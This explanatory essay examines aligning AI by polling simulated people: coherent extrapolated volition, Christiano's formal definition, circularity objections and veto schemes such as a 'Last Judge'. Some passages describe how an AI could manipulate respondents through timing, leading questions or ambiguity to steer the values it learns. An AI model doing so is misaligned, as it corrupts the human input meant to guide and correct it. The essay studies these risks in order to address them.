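# Aligning an AI by polling simulated people about their values, and what the AI must value before it can ask

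## Polling simulated people, and the circle it seems to involve

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people want them to pursue. It involves choosing a goal and solving the technical problem of getting a system to adopt and keep it. One family of proposals leaves the choice of goal to simulated people, which are computed models that answer as a particular or a typical human would. The AI simulates these people, gives them information and time to think, asks them what they value, and acts on their combined answer. "The poll" here means the whole procedure, from picking the people to combining their answers.

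The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the broader strategy indirect normativity. The designer specifies a procedure that would find the right values instead of listing them. *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Two proposals dominate the discussion. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that an AI do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) defined a goal by what one modelled human brain would settle on after a period of reflection that *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes as lasting centuries.

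The case for this indirect approach starts with the difficulty of listing human values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, which includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, and dozens more. The article describes even this list as incomplete. A complete list would still not specify how much health to give up for how much freedom, and programmers could not settle such trade-offs case by case because there are endlessly many. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model.

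Real people could answer some of the questions, but they are slow, and their first answers are often not their best. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who must pick a governance structure for a new company on the spot and gives a mediocre answer. According to the post, wiser versions of that person might be less confused and still be the same person. A simulated person might also be able to spend three centuries on how to trade off honesty against courage, which no living human can do.

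### The poll in six steps

Each step of the procedure looks like a piece of engineering, and each contains a decision that somebody has to make.

1. Choose the people. The hidden decision is who counts, and for how much. A reader's comment under the Arbital article lists rival schemes: equal weight for everyone now alive, for every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived; weight by present influence; weight for people who would have existed in future generations.

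2. Build the simulations. Someone must decide what evidence about a person the model has to fit. A model of what people do will differ from a model of what they say. *Why we need a theory of human values* sorts the practical methods for extracting a person's values into four classes and asks why anyone would expect them to point even vaguely in the same direction.

3. Set their conditions. The designer decides how much the simulated people learn, how long they think, and in whose company. "Know more" sounds neutral, yet Arbital concedes that it is complicated and value-laden. Nobody can absorb every fact at once, so someone picks an order, and someone also has to say when a change of mind counts as learning and when as manipulation.

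4. Put the question. Wording, timing and format all matter. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes how an AI could steer the answers by asking when respondents are tired or alert, by leading questions, or by deliberate ambiguity. Even honest questions can miss something if they come one at a time. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, object that item-by-item measures of language models fail to capture how competing values rank against each other, and they use a sorting method instead.

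5. Combine the answers. A rule must turn disagreement into one result, by majority, by strength of feeling, or by keeping only what all accept. Much of the field has avoided this decision: Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, observes that most earlier alignment work treats preferences as monolithic.

6. Act. The result might serve as a goal to maximise, a set of limits, or a veto on plans that the AI draws up by other means. It will also be silent on many things, and the AI needs some policy for the silence. Yudkowsky's proposal, as *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* notes, does not settle how the AI's actions should follow from the outcome.

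Other papers divide the procedure differently. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) splits the task into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on the target. These stages correspond roughly to the last three steps, since a project that polls real people doesn't need to build simulations. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify those values) and aggregation (how to combine them).

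### Three grades of simulation

The simplest kind of simulated person is a statistical model that takes someone's age, country and earlier survey answers and returns a probability for each possible answer to a question nobody has asked them. The model cannot think about the question, so at best it predicts what the person would say today.

A language model playing a person does more, because it can work from a description of somebody, give reasons for its answers, and respond to a counterargument. Developers already train AI systems on preferences generated by language models as well as on human ones, according to IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich. Those models need not be standing in for anyone in particular, so the practice is weak evidence about how faithful a persona would be. Personas do seem to share some human self-regard. Most people endorse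 a right not to be killed, especially in their own case, and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* says much the same of the personas that a base model (one trained only to continue text) simulates. This helps a poll, because a persona without self-interest would misrepresent the person. It also means that the AI must keep its respondents' attachment to their own survival separate from its own aims.

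An emulated brain is a computation that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and deliberate as its owner would. As early as 2012, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to planning around such emulations because the plan presupposes two fantastically powerful functions, one that turns a researcher into a causal model and one that orders the model to solve the problem. Its alternative was to work out directly how humans decide, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. This approach still involves hidden decisions. By the post's own account, even an AI friendly to nematode worms would need someone to decide how to combine the interests of many worms.

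*Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's idea, includes a reply to the complaint about computing power. The reply is that an AI told to follow whatever a certain program would eventually output need not run the program. It can reason about the likely output, much as a person can guess today what she will think tomorrow. Another participant answered that in practice the AI might have to run the program, and might use enormous resources to do it. If the reply holds, an AI could predict an emulation's answers without ever creating the emulation, and the grades would differ mainly in whether the AI tries to predict an answer given now or one given at the end of a long deliberation.

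The grade of simulation also determines how much the choices made in the third step matter. Nobody can educate a table of survey probabilities, so a predictor leaves almost nothing to choose in that step. With an emulated brain, the poll's result may depend almost entirely on those choices.

### The argument that the procedure is circular

The hidden decisions give rise to an objection, which runs as follows.

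1. The AI does not know what to value and needs the poll to find out.
2. Running the poll takes choices about whom to simulate, under what conditions, with what question and by what rule of combination.
3. Different choices give different answers.
4. Choosing well among them takes values.
5. So the AI needs values before it can run the poll that is supposed to provide them.

The premise that running the poll requires choices is hard to deny. Yudkowsky himself remarks that people have no display on the backs of their necks showing what they would want, so a designer has to define a procedure for working it out. The claim that different choices give different answers is empirical, and it may be true for some questions and not others. The word "well" is essential to the fourth premise, because an AI could make every choice by rolling dice, but nobody would then have a reason to follow the result.

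Towell makes a related argument in *The Policy*, a blog post about his novel of the same name. He argues that we can't compute what we would want on full reflection, so we build an AI to compute it. The AI must make assumptions about how to extrapolate, those assumptions determine the output, and we aren't clever enough to check it. He infers that an AI trustworthy enough to run the procedure would make it unnecessary, since we could just tell that AI to help humans flourish. This inference is too quick, because an AI could faithfully carry out a well-specified poll without knowing what flourishing is, just as a clerk can count votes honestly without knowing who ought to win. His point about assumptions that nobody can check is harder to answer.

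"The AI needs values" can mean at least three things, and the replies to them differ.

It may mean that the AI needs a motive to run the poll and obey it. A machine could predict the simulated people's answers perfectly and still not act on them. David Hume held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, and *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that if he was right, we can't count on an intelligent machine to behave morally just because it has discovered the moral facts. So the motive has to come from somewhere other than the poll, but designers can supply it as they would any other goal, without a theory of the good. The hard part is getting the motive exactly right. An agent that already prefers some values to others, and expects the answers to determine its future values, has a reason to use the tricks that Armstrong describes.

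The objection can also be read as being about the designers, who must fill in the specification. Baum argues that they have to do this at the start and cannot leave it to the AI. This isn't strictly circular, because the designers' values don't come from the poll. But they lose the neutrality that made polling attractive. For example, a programmer who hoped to keep her own ethics out of the machine puts some of it in when she decides whether children count.

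The deepest version of the circularity objection is that no one can defend a choice of procedure without assuming some values. Towell describes this as a regress, in which what I would want after reflection depends on how I reflect, and how I should reflect depends on what I value. This is probably true, but it applies equally to a designer who writes values in by hand and to anyone who tries to make up her own mind about ethics, so it gives no reason to prefer another method to polling. It does refute the claim that polling needs no moral starting point.

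### When the circle is harmless

Here *c* stands for one complete set of choices across the six steps, and *V(c)* for the values that the poll returns under those choices. If *V(c)* is the same for every reasonable *c*, the circle is harmless, because the designers' values would influence the choices without changing the poll's result.

Much depends on which procedures count as "reasonable". Yudkowsky observes that one could call something a volition-extrapolating procedure even if it replaces a man with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Nobody expects that *c* to agree with the others, so somebody has to draw a boundary that excludes it. Drawing the boundary is a small commitment if all the procedures inside a wide one agree, but if they agree only when it is narrowed to a handful of favoured procedures, choosing the boundary has already settled most of the answer. Nobody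 knows which is the case. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* says that, without superhuman intelligence and enough computing power, it is very difficult to be sure that extrapolation converges at all or that it has a unique limit.

A second way out of the circle is to let the simulated people revise the procedure. The designers start from *c₀*, and the revisions give *c₁*, then *c₂*, and so on. If every reasonable starting point leads to the same end, an early mistake only delays the result. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* wanted the initial principles to permit this kind of fundamental correction, and added that they must start out good enough for it to work. But another feared that the simulated person's first decisions about his surroundings would shape his later ones, and that small differences would grow.

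People outside the simulation might also make the corrections. According to Arbital, if a poll returns no coherent answer to anything, its designers probably chose a silly way to construe what people want and should think again. The article adds that repeated redesigns are risky, because after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passes inspection is likely to be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

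The circle is vicious when reasonable choices about how to set up the poll lead to different answers, and each answer supports the choices that produced it. If only people now alive are polled, they might give future generations little weight, which would support leaving them out. If the poll includes proxies for the unborn, the respondents might give future generations great weight, which would support including them. Neither result gives a reason to adopt the other. Yet the respondents in both polls might forbid an AI to turn everyone into paperclips, so the circle can be vicious for one question and harmless for another.

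### Substructural values

"Substructural values" (a label of convenience, not an established term in the literature) are the commitments that an AI or its designers must act on to run the poll at all. Object-level values are what the poll is meant to find out, such as how much weight animals or future people should get. The same subject can involve both kinds. For example, simulated people can be polled on whether animals matter, but someone must first decide whether to simulate any animals as respondents.

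Some substructural values are moral in the ordinary sense. They cover whom to count, what the AI may do to a simulated person to get an answer, and how to treat a minority that will not be persuaded. They also cover how the AI should act before the poll ends. If it learns what humans value only when the poll ends, it has no moral guidance until then and may do great damage while it waits, as a participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* warned.

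The AI also needs commitments that are not moral and that the word "values" fits only loosely. One is a prior, meaning a view of how plausible each hypothesis is before the evidence arrives. In one method discussed under *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, the AI takes a long record that a human produced and looks for the program most likely to have generated it, so the prior helps determine who answers the poll. Another is a decision theory, a rule for choosing an action based on beliefs and values. *Superintelligence 25*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, covers such components and a disagreement about them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrates on technical problems that it thinks people cannot safely delegate to an AI, while Christiano argues that the AI can take over decision theory as well.

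His argument, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, depends on having the AI evaluate actions instead of possible worlds. Normally, *U(w)* would be how good I would judge a possible world *w* to be after idealised reflection, and the AI would pick the action *a* with the highest expected value of *U(w)* given that it does *a*. That requires a probability distribution over worlds and an account of what "given that it does *a*" means. Christiano replaces *U(w)* with *U′(a)*, how good I would judge the action itself to be after the same reflection, and has the AI maximise the expected value of *U′(a)*. The reflecting person then has to work out the right decision theory, so the designer need not commit to one. But the expected value still depends on the AI's beliefs, so the AI needs a workable prior from the start to guess what the reflection would conclude.

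Perhaps a rough prior is enough. A commenter in *Superintelligence 25* points out that many organisms thrive with very poor models of the world. An AI can also usually detect a bad prior because it leads to bad predictions, whereas leaving out people who ought to count would not make any of its predictions fail. But the AI loses this check when it predicts what a person would conclude after three hundred years of thought in a simulation that nobody runs, because no observation could show that the prediction was wrong.

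## Coherent extrapolated volition: specify a fair process and let it find the values

In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He hoped the designers' first procedure would only need to be satisfactory, because the people it polls could use it to design a better one. The result might be an improved poll, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. So CEV's defenders can admit that it starts with some values, as long as these are few and most people could accept them.

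### What extrapolation means

In Arbital's example of extrapolation, a friend asks me for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so I bring her lemonade. I have added a fact she lacked to my model of her mind and worked out what she would then have asked for. In the 2004 paper, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

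Arbital's article lists three ways to extrapolate a person. The first is to give them more knowledge, as with the juice and the diamond. The second is to let them consider more arguments. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is to give them more self-knowledge and self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and believes he does so out of goodness, might stop if he saw a printout of his emotions and found bitterness towards the people who wear them. The 2004 paper also includes people growing up further together in the extrapolation, because a person who made all his decisions alone in a padded cell would miss whatever other people do to make him kinder.

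A person's extrapolated volition can differ greatly from anything they now say. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, although he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the murder. Most people would welcome that conclusion, but the AI reaches it by favoring Fred's belief and hope over his hatred, and Arbital's article leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the rest.

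Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to track how far an extrapolation has gone. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky wants people to be even more cautious with each other. If someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should stop there, because humans extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives.

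### Why use a process at all

In Arbital's example, if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI, they would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that whatever an extremely powerful agent wants is probably what will happen. If so, the Greeks' descendants would have had to live with that instruction. People today have no guarantee that their own values will look any better in a thousand years.

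Letting the AI's values drift would not have helped the Greeks, since not every change is an improvement. Telling it to adopt whatever people would believe a thousand years later would not have worked either, because the AI's own actions would influence those beliefs, and by then people might have altered their brains and accidentally left themselves in a permanent, blissful stupor. The Greeks needed a test of moral progress that did not presuppose which values were right. CEV counts a change of values as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better.

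The example persuades partly because modern readers already reject the Greek answer. A Greek who prized death in battle because he expected the gods to reward it might change his mind if he learned that those gods didn't exist. But one who prized it for its own sake might still do so after learning every relevant fact. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) lists convergence as a possible advantage of extrapolating values, and its example also depends on correcting a factual belief. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, their desires may grow closer if both learn that neither exists. The paper leaves open how far values would converge in general. Still, the Greeks would have had good reason to prefer extrapolation to a fixed list, because it keeps any value that survives reflection and can drop one that doesn't.

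Fairness is another reason. The people who happen to build the AI are, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests this idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build the AI and humble enough to fear that they might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. He would refuse to implement the Qur'an, so telling him to do that would be useless. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They should then follow their own advice. The argument works on programmers who already doubt themselves and accept that the same rules should bind them and their enemies. Yudkowsky sets aside projects that lack this caution, and he says he doesn't know whether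 the cautious ones would still have anything to fight over.

CEV is also meant to let people agree on a process before anyone knows its result. Arbital's article describes two imaginary physicists, Millikan and Nannikan. Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it has a millionth of that. Neither wants the other's figure in the AI, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would satisfy neither. But both could agree to give the AI probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass from the evidence. In the same way, people who disagree about values might agree on how to extrapolate them.

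The analogy is weaker than it looks. An electron has the same mass however anyone measures it, so a bad method will eventually give results that conflict with other measurements. CEV has no such independent check, because a different way of extrapolating people may give a different answer. Arbital's article also concedes that people probably don't all share the same underlying moral questions. Bargaining still gives people a reason to extrapolate everyone. If Alice wants the AI to extrapolate her alone, she has little to offer Carol and Dennis. Extrapolating everyone is an obvious arrangement for all of them to settle on, and agreeing to it is easiest before the AI has produced an answer that somebody hates.

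### What "coherent" adds

The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and does not intervene where they disagree. For example, nearly everyone might still object to being turned into paperclips after any amount of reflection, so the AI would prevent that. People might never agree about pizza toppings, so it would let them choose their own.

Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In the 2004 paper, a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Arbital's article therefore suggests that animals could be safe even if only a few people cared about them, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. But such results also depend on where the bargaining between groups starts.

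Yudkowsky first proposed that stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Later in the same paper, he decided against putting such rules into the starting procedure. If people must compromise on how to remove a rule that requires compromise, the rule is almost impossible to remove, so the programmers' precaution could last for ever. He kept the rules only as a suggestion for how a pleasant future might work.

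CEV is also not neutral when it leaves disagreements alone, because doing so tends to favour whatever arrangement is already in place. For example, if extrapolated humanity were evenly split on whether anyone may own an artificial mind, an AI that stayed out of the matter would let the existing owners keep theirs.

### The systems underneath

Arbital concedes that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden. Arbital's *Value-laden* defines a category as value-laden if an agent needs a great deal of information about human goals to pick out its members reliably. For example, programmers may want an AI to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in a thyroid hormone probably isn't important, but a 5 per cent rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state probably is. The AI can use biology to predict both changes, but it also needs to know what people care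 about to identify which one is important.

The poll relies on many such categories. No simulation will behave exactly like the brain it copies, because brains are almost certainly chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow. Designers therefore have to settle for an "adequate" simulation, meaning one that is close enough in the respects people care about. "More arguments" also needs a filter, and LessWrong's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets a condition on which arguments count. Sometimes a broader, simpler category will do. For example, an AI can minimize all side effects and ask its operators about the rest, without knowing which ones are important. But designers can't let the simulated people hear everything instead of defining "know more", because those people would then hear manipulative messages too.

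The remedy in Arbital's article is to run CEV on top of two other systems:

1. At the bottom is a goal-learning system, which people can teach by training instead of writing every goal out formally.
2. What they teach it is to "Do What I Know I Mean" (DWIKIM). The resulting AI has a psychological model of its instructors and uses it to interpret their requests.
3. The instructors then tell this AI to carry out CEV, and it works out what they mean by terms such as "know more". The CEV system may later rewrite itself.

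Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* has six levels, with DWIKIM fourth and CEV sixth. An AI at the lowest level, told to cure a cancer, might propose a plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient, and its users would have to veto it. A DWIKIM system can guess that they want the patient to be healthier. At the fifth level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the AI also notices when further knowledge might change a user's mind.

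This stack removes one form of the circularity, because the AI needs to know only what a few living people mean, not what is good, to interpret its instructions. Those people can correct it when it guesses wrong, and its guesses are far easier to check than a claim about what humanity would want after centuries of thought.

But DWIKIM can recover a meaning only if the instructors have one. Suppose the AI must decide whether the simulated people may listen to a preacher so charismatic that nine in ten listeners convert. If the instructors have never considered the question, there is nothing they know they mean. The AI could extrapolate what they would say, but that would be a small poll with the same undecided choices about information and time. Or it could ask them, which is closer to Arbital's advice that at the fifth level the AI should usually warn the user and not act on its guess. The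 instructors would then have to decide for themselves. So the stack moves the circularity to the instructors and narrows it from the whole of ethics to questions about how to run a poll. Some of those questions are still ethical, and a handful of people answer them for everyone.

Errors in the lower systems can also cause errors in the systems that depend on them. Suppose programmers teach an AI the category "person" with examples: Alice, Bob and Carol are people, while rocks, shoes and cats are not. The AI then encounters a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope of reviving its owner. By many simple measures, the brain is more like a rock than like Alice. If CEV used this category to decide whose volition to extrapolate, it could leave out someone the programmers would have wanted to include.

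The goal-learning system must also have no reason to manipulate its teachers. Armstrong found a complete solution for agents that assign probabilities to many possible utility functions, or ways of scoring outcomes. He cautioned that nobody yet knew of a general agent with the features this solution requires.

Yudkowsky has a separate reply to the charge that CEV uses wisdom to define wisdom. A person can ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask how that wiser self would define it, and continue until the answer stops changing. She couldn't do this with the made-up word "flongy", because she would have no idea which direction to start in. This turns the circle into a sequence with a first step, but that step relies on "knew more", so the instructors' reading of that term shapes everything that follows. Yudkowsky also allows that different satisfactory starting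 points may lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He is content with any of them as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live", which is itself a value judgement from outside the process.

### Is "not being a jerk" enough?

CEV's defenders can accept all this and reply that the remaining commitment is small. Arbital's article describes it as trying not to be a jerk. Someone who argues that every choice is equally selfish, so he may as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe, is being a jerk. So is someone who gives everybody a volcano lair because he likes volcano lairs. Extrapolating only one's friends is unfair to everyone else, and granting people's requests literally would let them hurt themselves. The article concludes that doing what everyone would agree on if they knew more is about the least jerky option left.

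This argument rules out some terrible options, but it does not single out CEV. A commenter on the article imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could share all resources equally among living people or leave everything where it is, and people could justifiably object to either. The commenter adds that equal votes are an odd way to prevent conflict, because they take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to cause trouble. Aiming for fairness and aiming to prevent conflict would lead to different polls. Arbital draws on both aims in its reasons for polling only living humans.

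People also disagree about what counts as imposing on others. In an exchange in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, a libertarian worries that CEV could coerce individuals who reject its result. Yudkowsky answers that building libertarianism into the AI would make that choice on behalf of all humankind, so each can accuse the other of being a jerk. His better argument is that a collective process can later hand power over to individuals, while an AI that serves each person's separate wishes has no way to redesign itself as a whole. This gives anyone who suspects they may be wrong a reason to prefer the collective process, because people can undo it, but it won't reassure a libertarian who expects the majority to keep its power.

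The commitment has conflicting implications when the people polled would mistreat someone outside the poll. Arbital's article supposes that 90 per cent of humanity, after any reasonable extrapolation, would be happy to let people create artificial persons and hurt them. Respecting the voters' wishes would then leave the victims unprotected. Yudkowsky writes that he would decline to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them, and he thinks a CEV should decline too. He therefore needs some way to refuse a result that the process has reached correctly.

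### One person who may stop it

The 2004 paper suggests a "Last Judge", somebody chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. In Arbital's version, if the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else, and explosives might go off in the judge's room. These precautions limit the judge to at most one bit of information, which is enough to prevent a disaster but not to impose the judge's own preferences on the future. Yudkowsky similarly allows the programmers to switch the process off but not to steer it.

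A team that vetoes results and tries again gains influence with each attempt and can end up steering the outcome, because choosing one of *n* designs conveys up to log₂ *n* bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, or 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries would give the team 4 bits, and he would be extremely reluctant to let anyone make that many in search of a good design.

The harder problem is knowing when to veto. Checking the result of CEV before acting on it protects people against mistakes, but it also tempts whoever checks to override a result that is merely unwelcome. Suppose the Greeks carry out CEV, see a future without glorious deaths in battle, and stop it in horror. If they instead refuse on principle to look, a fault in their design could turn the world into paperclips.

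The judge's reaction is a poor guide, because Yudkowsky is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but recoil from interracial marriage. Looking could also be dangerous, because the simulated future could contain material that damages or takes control of the mind of anyone who sees it.

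Arbital's article also describes a check that relies on more people. It has four stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them approve or reject the first result but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
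4. The contributors vote on this second result, and the AI shuts down if they reject it too.

This could protect the artificial persons from the selfish 90 per cent. But it would also give the builders a veto that nobody else has, and CEV was proposed partly because the builders deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

A project could instead tell a single judge to stop only obvious catastrophes, such as a world turned into paperclips. That would keep him from blocking progress that merely shocks him. But he would still have to decide whether a happy, well-run society that keeps artificial people as slaves is a catastrophe, and he could not leave that question to the poll, because the people polled have already approved of that society.

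## Defining the goal as the output of a simulated person's deliberation

CEV needs someone to interpret phrases such as "know more", and perhaps a judge who can refuse the result. Paul Christiano's 2012 definition leaves the interpreting to a single simulated person. It defines the AI's goal mathematically, as maximizing the number this person would return after thinking for as long as she liked with the help of an unlimited computer.

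Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal an AI could pursue without restrictions and not obviously cause something terrible. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### The definition

The construction has five steps:

1. Researchers record what goes into one person's brain and what comes out, for instance with brain imaging. The record is *D*.
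2. They define the person, *H*, as the shortest computer program that reproduces the record.
3. They define an environment, *T*, which is a computer with unlimited speed and memory that *H* can use.
4. *H* thinks, runs experiments on *T* and eventually returns a number, *U*.
5. The AI takes the action with the highest expected *U*.

In simplified notation, with *x* for inputs, *y* for outputs and *ℓ(p)* for the length of a program *p*:

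- *D* = (*x₁, y₁*), …, (*xₙ, yₙ*)
- *H* = the *p* with the smallest *ℓ(p)* such that *p(x₁…xᵢ) = yᵢ* for every *i* up to *n*
- *U* = the number that *H* returns at the end of its interaction with *T*
- *a\** = the action *a* that maximises E[*U* | *a*]

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this definition of *U* to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. No one can count that far, but *n* is a definite number that a mathematician can estimate. The AI is likewise supposed to reason about *U* without computing it.

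Some parts of this definition are exact. The record is a finite file. Once the designers choose a programming language and a rule for ties, "the shortest program that reproduces *D*" refers to one particular program, though no general method can find it. *T* is exact too. Christiano suggested that it could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. So *U* is a definite number, provided the interaction ends.

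The definition does not guarantee that *H* will behave like the person in situations unlike those in the record, that she will stay sane, or that her conclusions will be good. It doesn't even guarantee that she will finish, because she might accidentally start a program that runs forever. A time limit could stop any program after, say, a million years, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run computations of any length.

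An AI could raise *U*, even though *U* is a fixed mathematical quantity, because the person can use *T* to simulate a world like ours with the AI in it, see what the AI does, and return a high number only if she approves. This resembles a trade, because the person cares about our world, which the AI has power over, and she controls the number, which is all the AI cares about.

### What the person takes over

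An AI with this goal needs no opinion on whether animals matter or how much weight to give future people. It only has to predict what the simulated person would conclude. She also makes most of the choices that a poll's designers would otherwise make, such as what to read, which arguments to hear, and whether to bring in other people. She could emulate those people or find them in a simulated copy of Earth. If she thinks everyone should have a say, she can poll everyone and choose how to combine their answers. If she decides that maximising a number is a bad way to guide an AI, she can give high scores to an AI that replaces itself with something better.

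The strongest argument for the definition is that it gives every moral question to a simulated person with all the time and computing power she wants, while the AI only maximises a quantity. The definition also leaves open whether people discover moral truths or invent them.

Christiano's definition also avoids a difficulty in inferring values from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what people want from what they do. But a chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and his moves fit both explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that a general preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones and the ones people find reasonable are complex. Christiano's definition needs only a model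 of what the person does, because the simulated person works out for herself what she wants.

### What the designers still choose

The designers have to choose whom to simulate. Someone with very low intelligence would presumably fail, but nobody knows how much intelligence the task requires. The person's character also matters, because if her values turn out to be largely selfish, she might tell the AI to look after her and her simulated companions instead of the people outside the simulation.

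The designers also choose the simulated person's surroundings. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care about others who suffer. The post concludes that every decision about what to model is a decision about what matters to ethics. That is not quite right for *H*, because the shortest program will have whatever features it needs to fit the record, but the designers do face the same question when they decide whether the person in *T* ever has to eat.

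Even a comfortable environment could change her views. Christiano noted that someone who found herself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation. She might then care more about hypothetical people than she used to.

Someone must also decide when the simulation stops. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, which people have far less practice in answering. Letting the simulated person decide when she has finished partly answers this objection, but she might stop too early, or spend for ever enjoying a world she controls completely. The exact stopping point would matter little if her conclusions eventually settled, but nobody has shown that they would.

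Finally, the designers decide that the answer will be a number and that the AI will maximise it. According to the same post, this brings in consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. The person can limit this by giving low scores to an AI that breaks promises or violates rights, whatever the results. She can do less about the other problem described in the post, that a powerful AI maximising a close approximation to the right goal may produce a very different world from the one the right goal would have.

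### When the shortest program is not the person

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described how a prior favouring short programs can go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and follows simple laws, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe. A program that models only her brain has to specify a huge amount of detail about it. A program that runs the laws of physics from the beginning produces her brain along with everything else, and needs only some extra code to locate her. This program fits the record of her behaviour perfectly, but it can't be used to simulate her at a new computer, because it has no input for what she would see on the screen.

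A longer record might make matters worse, because the program for her brain would have to include more detail while the program for the universe would stay about the same length. Christiano also considered that another agent might be simulating her. In that case, the shortest program might describe the simulator, who could reproduce the record faithfully and then return whatever number he wanted.

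The designers could penalise programs that take a long time to run, which would count heavily against any that simulate a universe. But this might favour a crude imitation of the person over an accurate one, because the crude one runs faster. All the candidate programs fit the record, so the designers can't use it to determine which penalty is right. They have to choose one themselves, and a mistake could let someone else determine the AI's values.

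### Can the AI take over decision theory too?

The AI also needs to know what E[*U* | *a*] means. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. *U* is a mathematical constant, so nothing the AI does in our world can change it. Every action then has the same expected *U*, unless the AI suspects that it is the copy the person is simulating. The definition works more naturally with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy as if it were choosing for every accurate copy of itself. The goal therefore seems to depend on a disputed theory of rational choice.

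Christiano's later proposal, *U′(a)*, avoids part of this problem by having the person score actions directly. Suppose another AI has already helped ours because it predicted that ours would give something up to return the favour. Under one decision theory, our AI should do nothing in return, since it already has the help, while under another it should be the kind of agent that returns favours. With *U′(a)*, the AI takes whichever action it predicts the person would score higher.

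Arbital's article on the proposal discusses whether the reflecting person could understand the consequences of each action well enough to score it. Christiano replies that she only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't foresee some consequence, it also can't foresee that she would object to it. And if people would trust her reflection with the whole future, that reflection ought to be able to evaluate one action.

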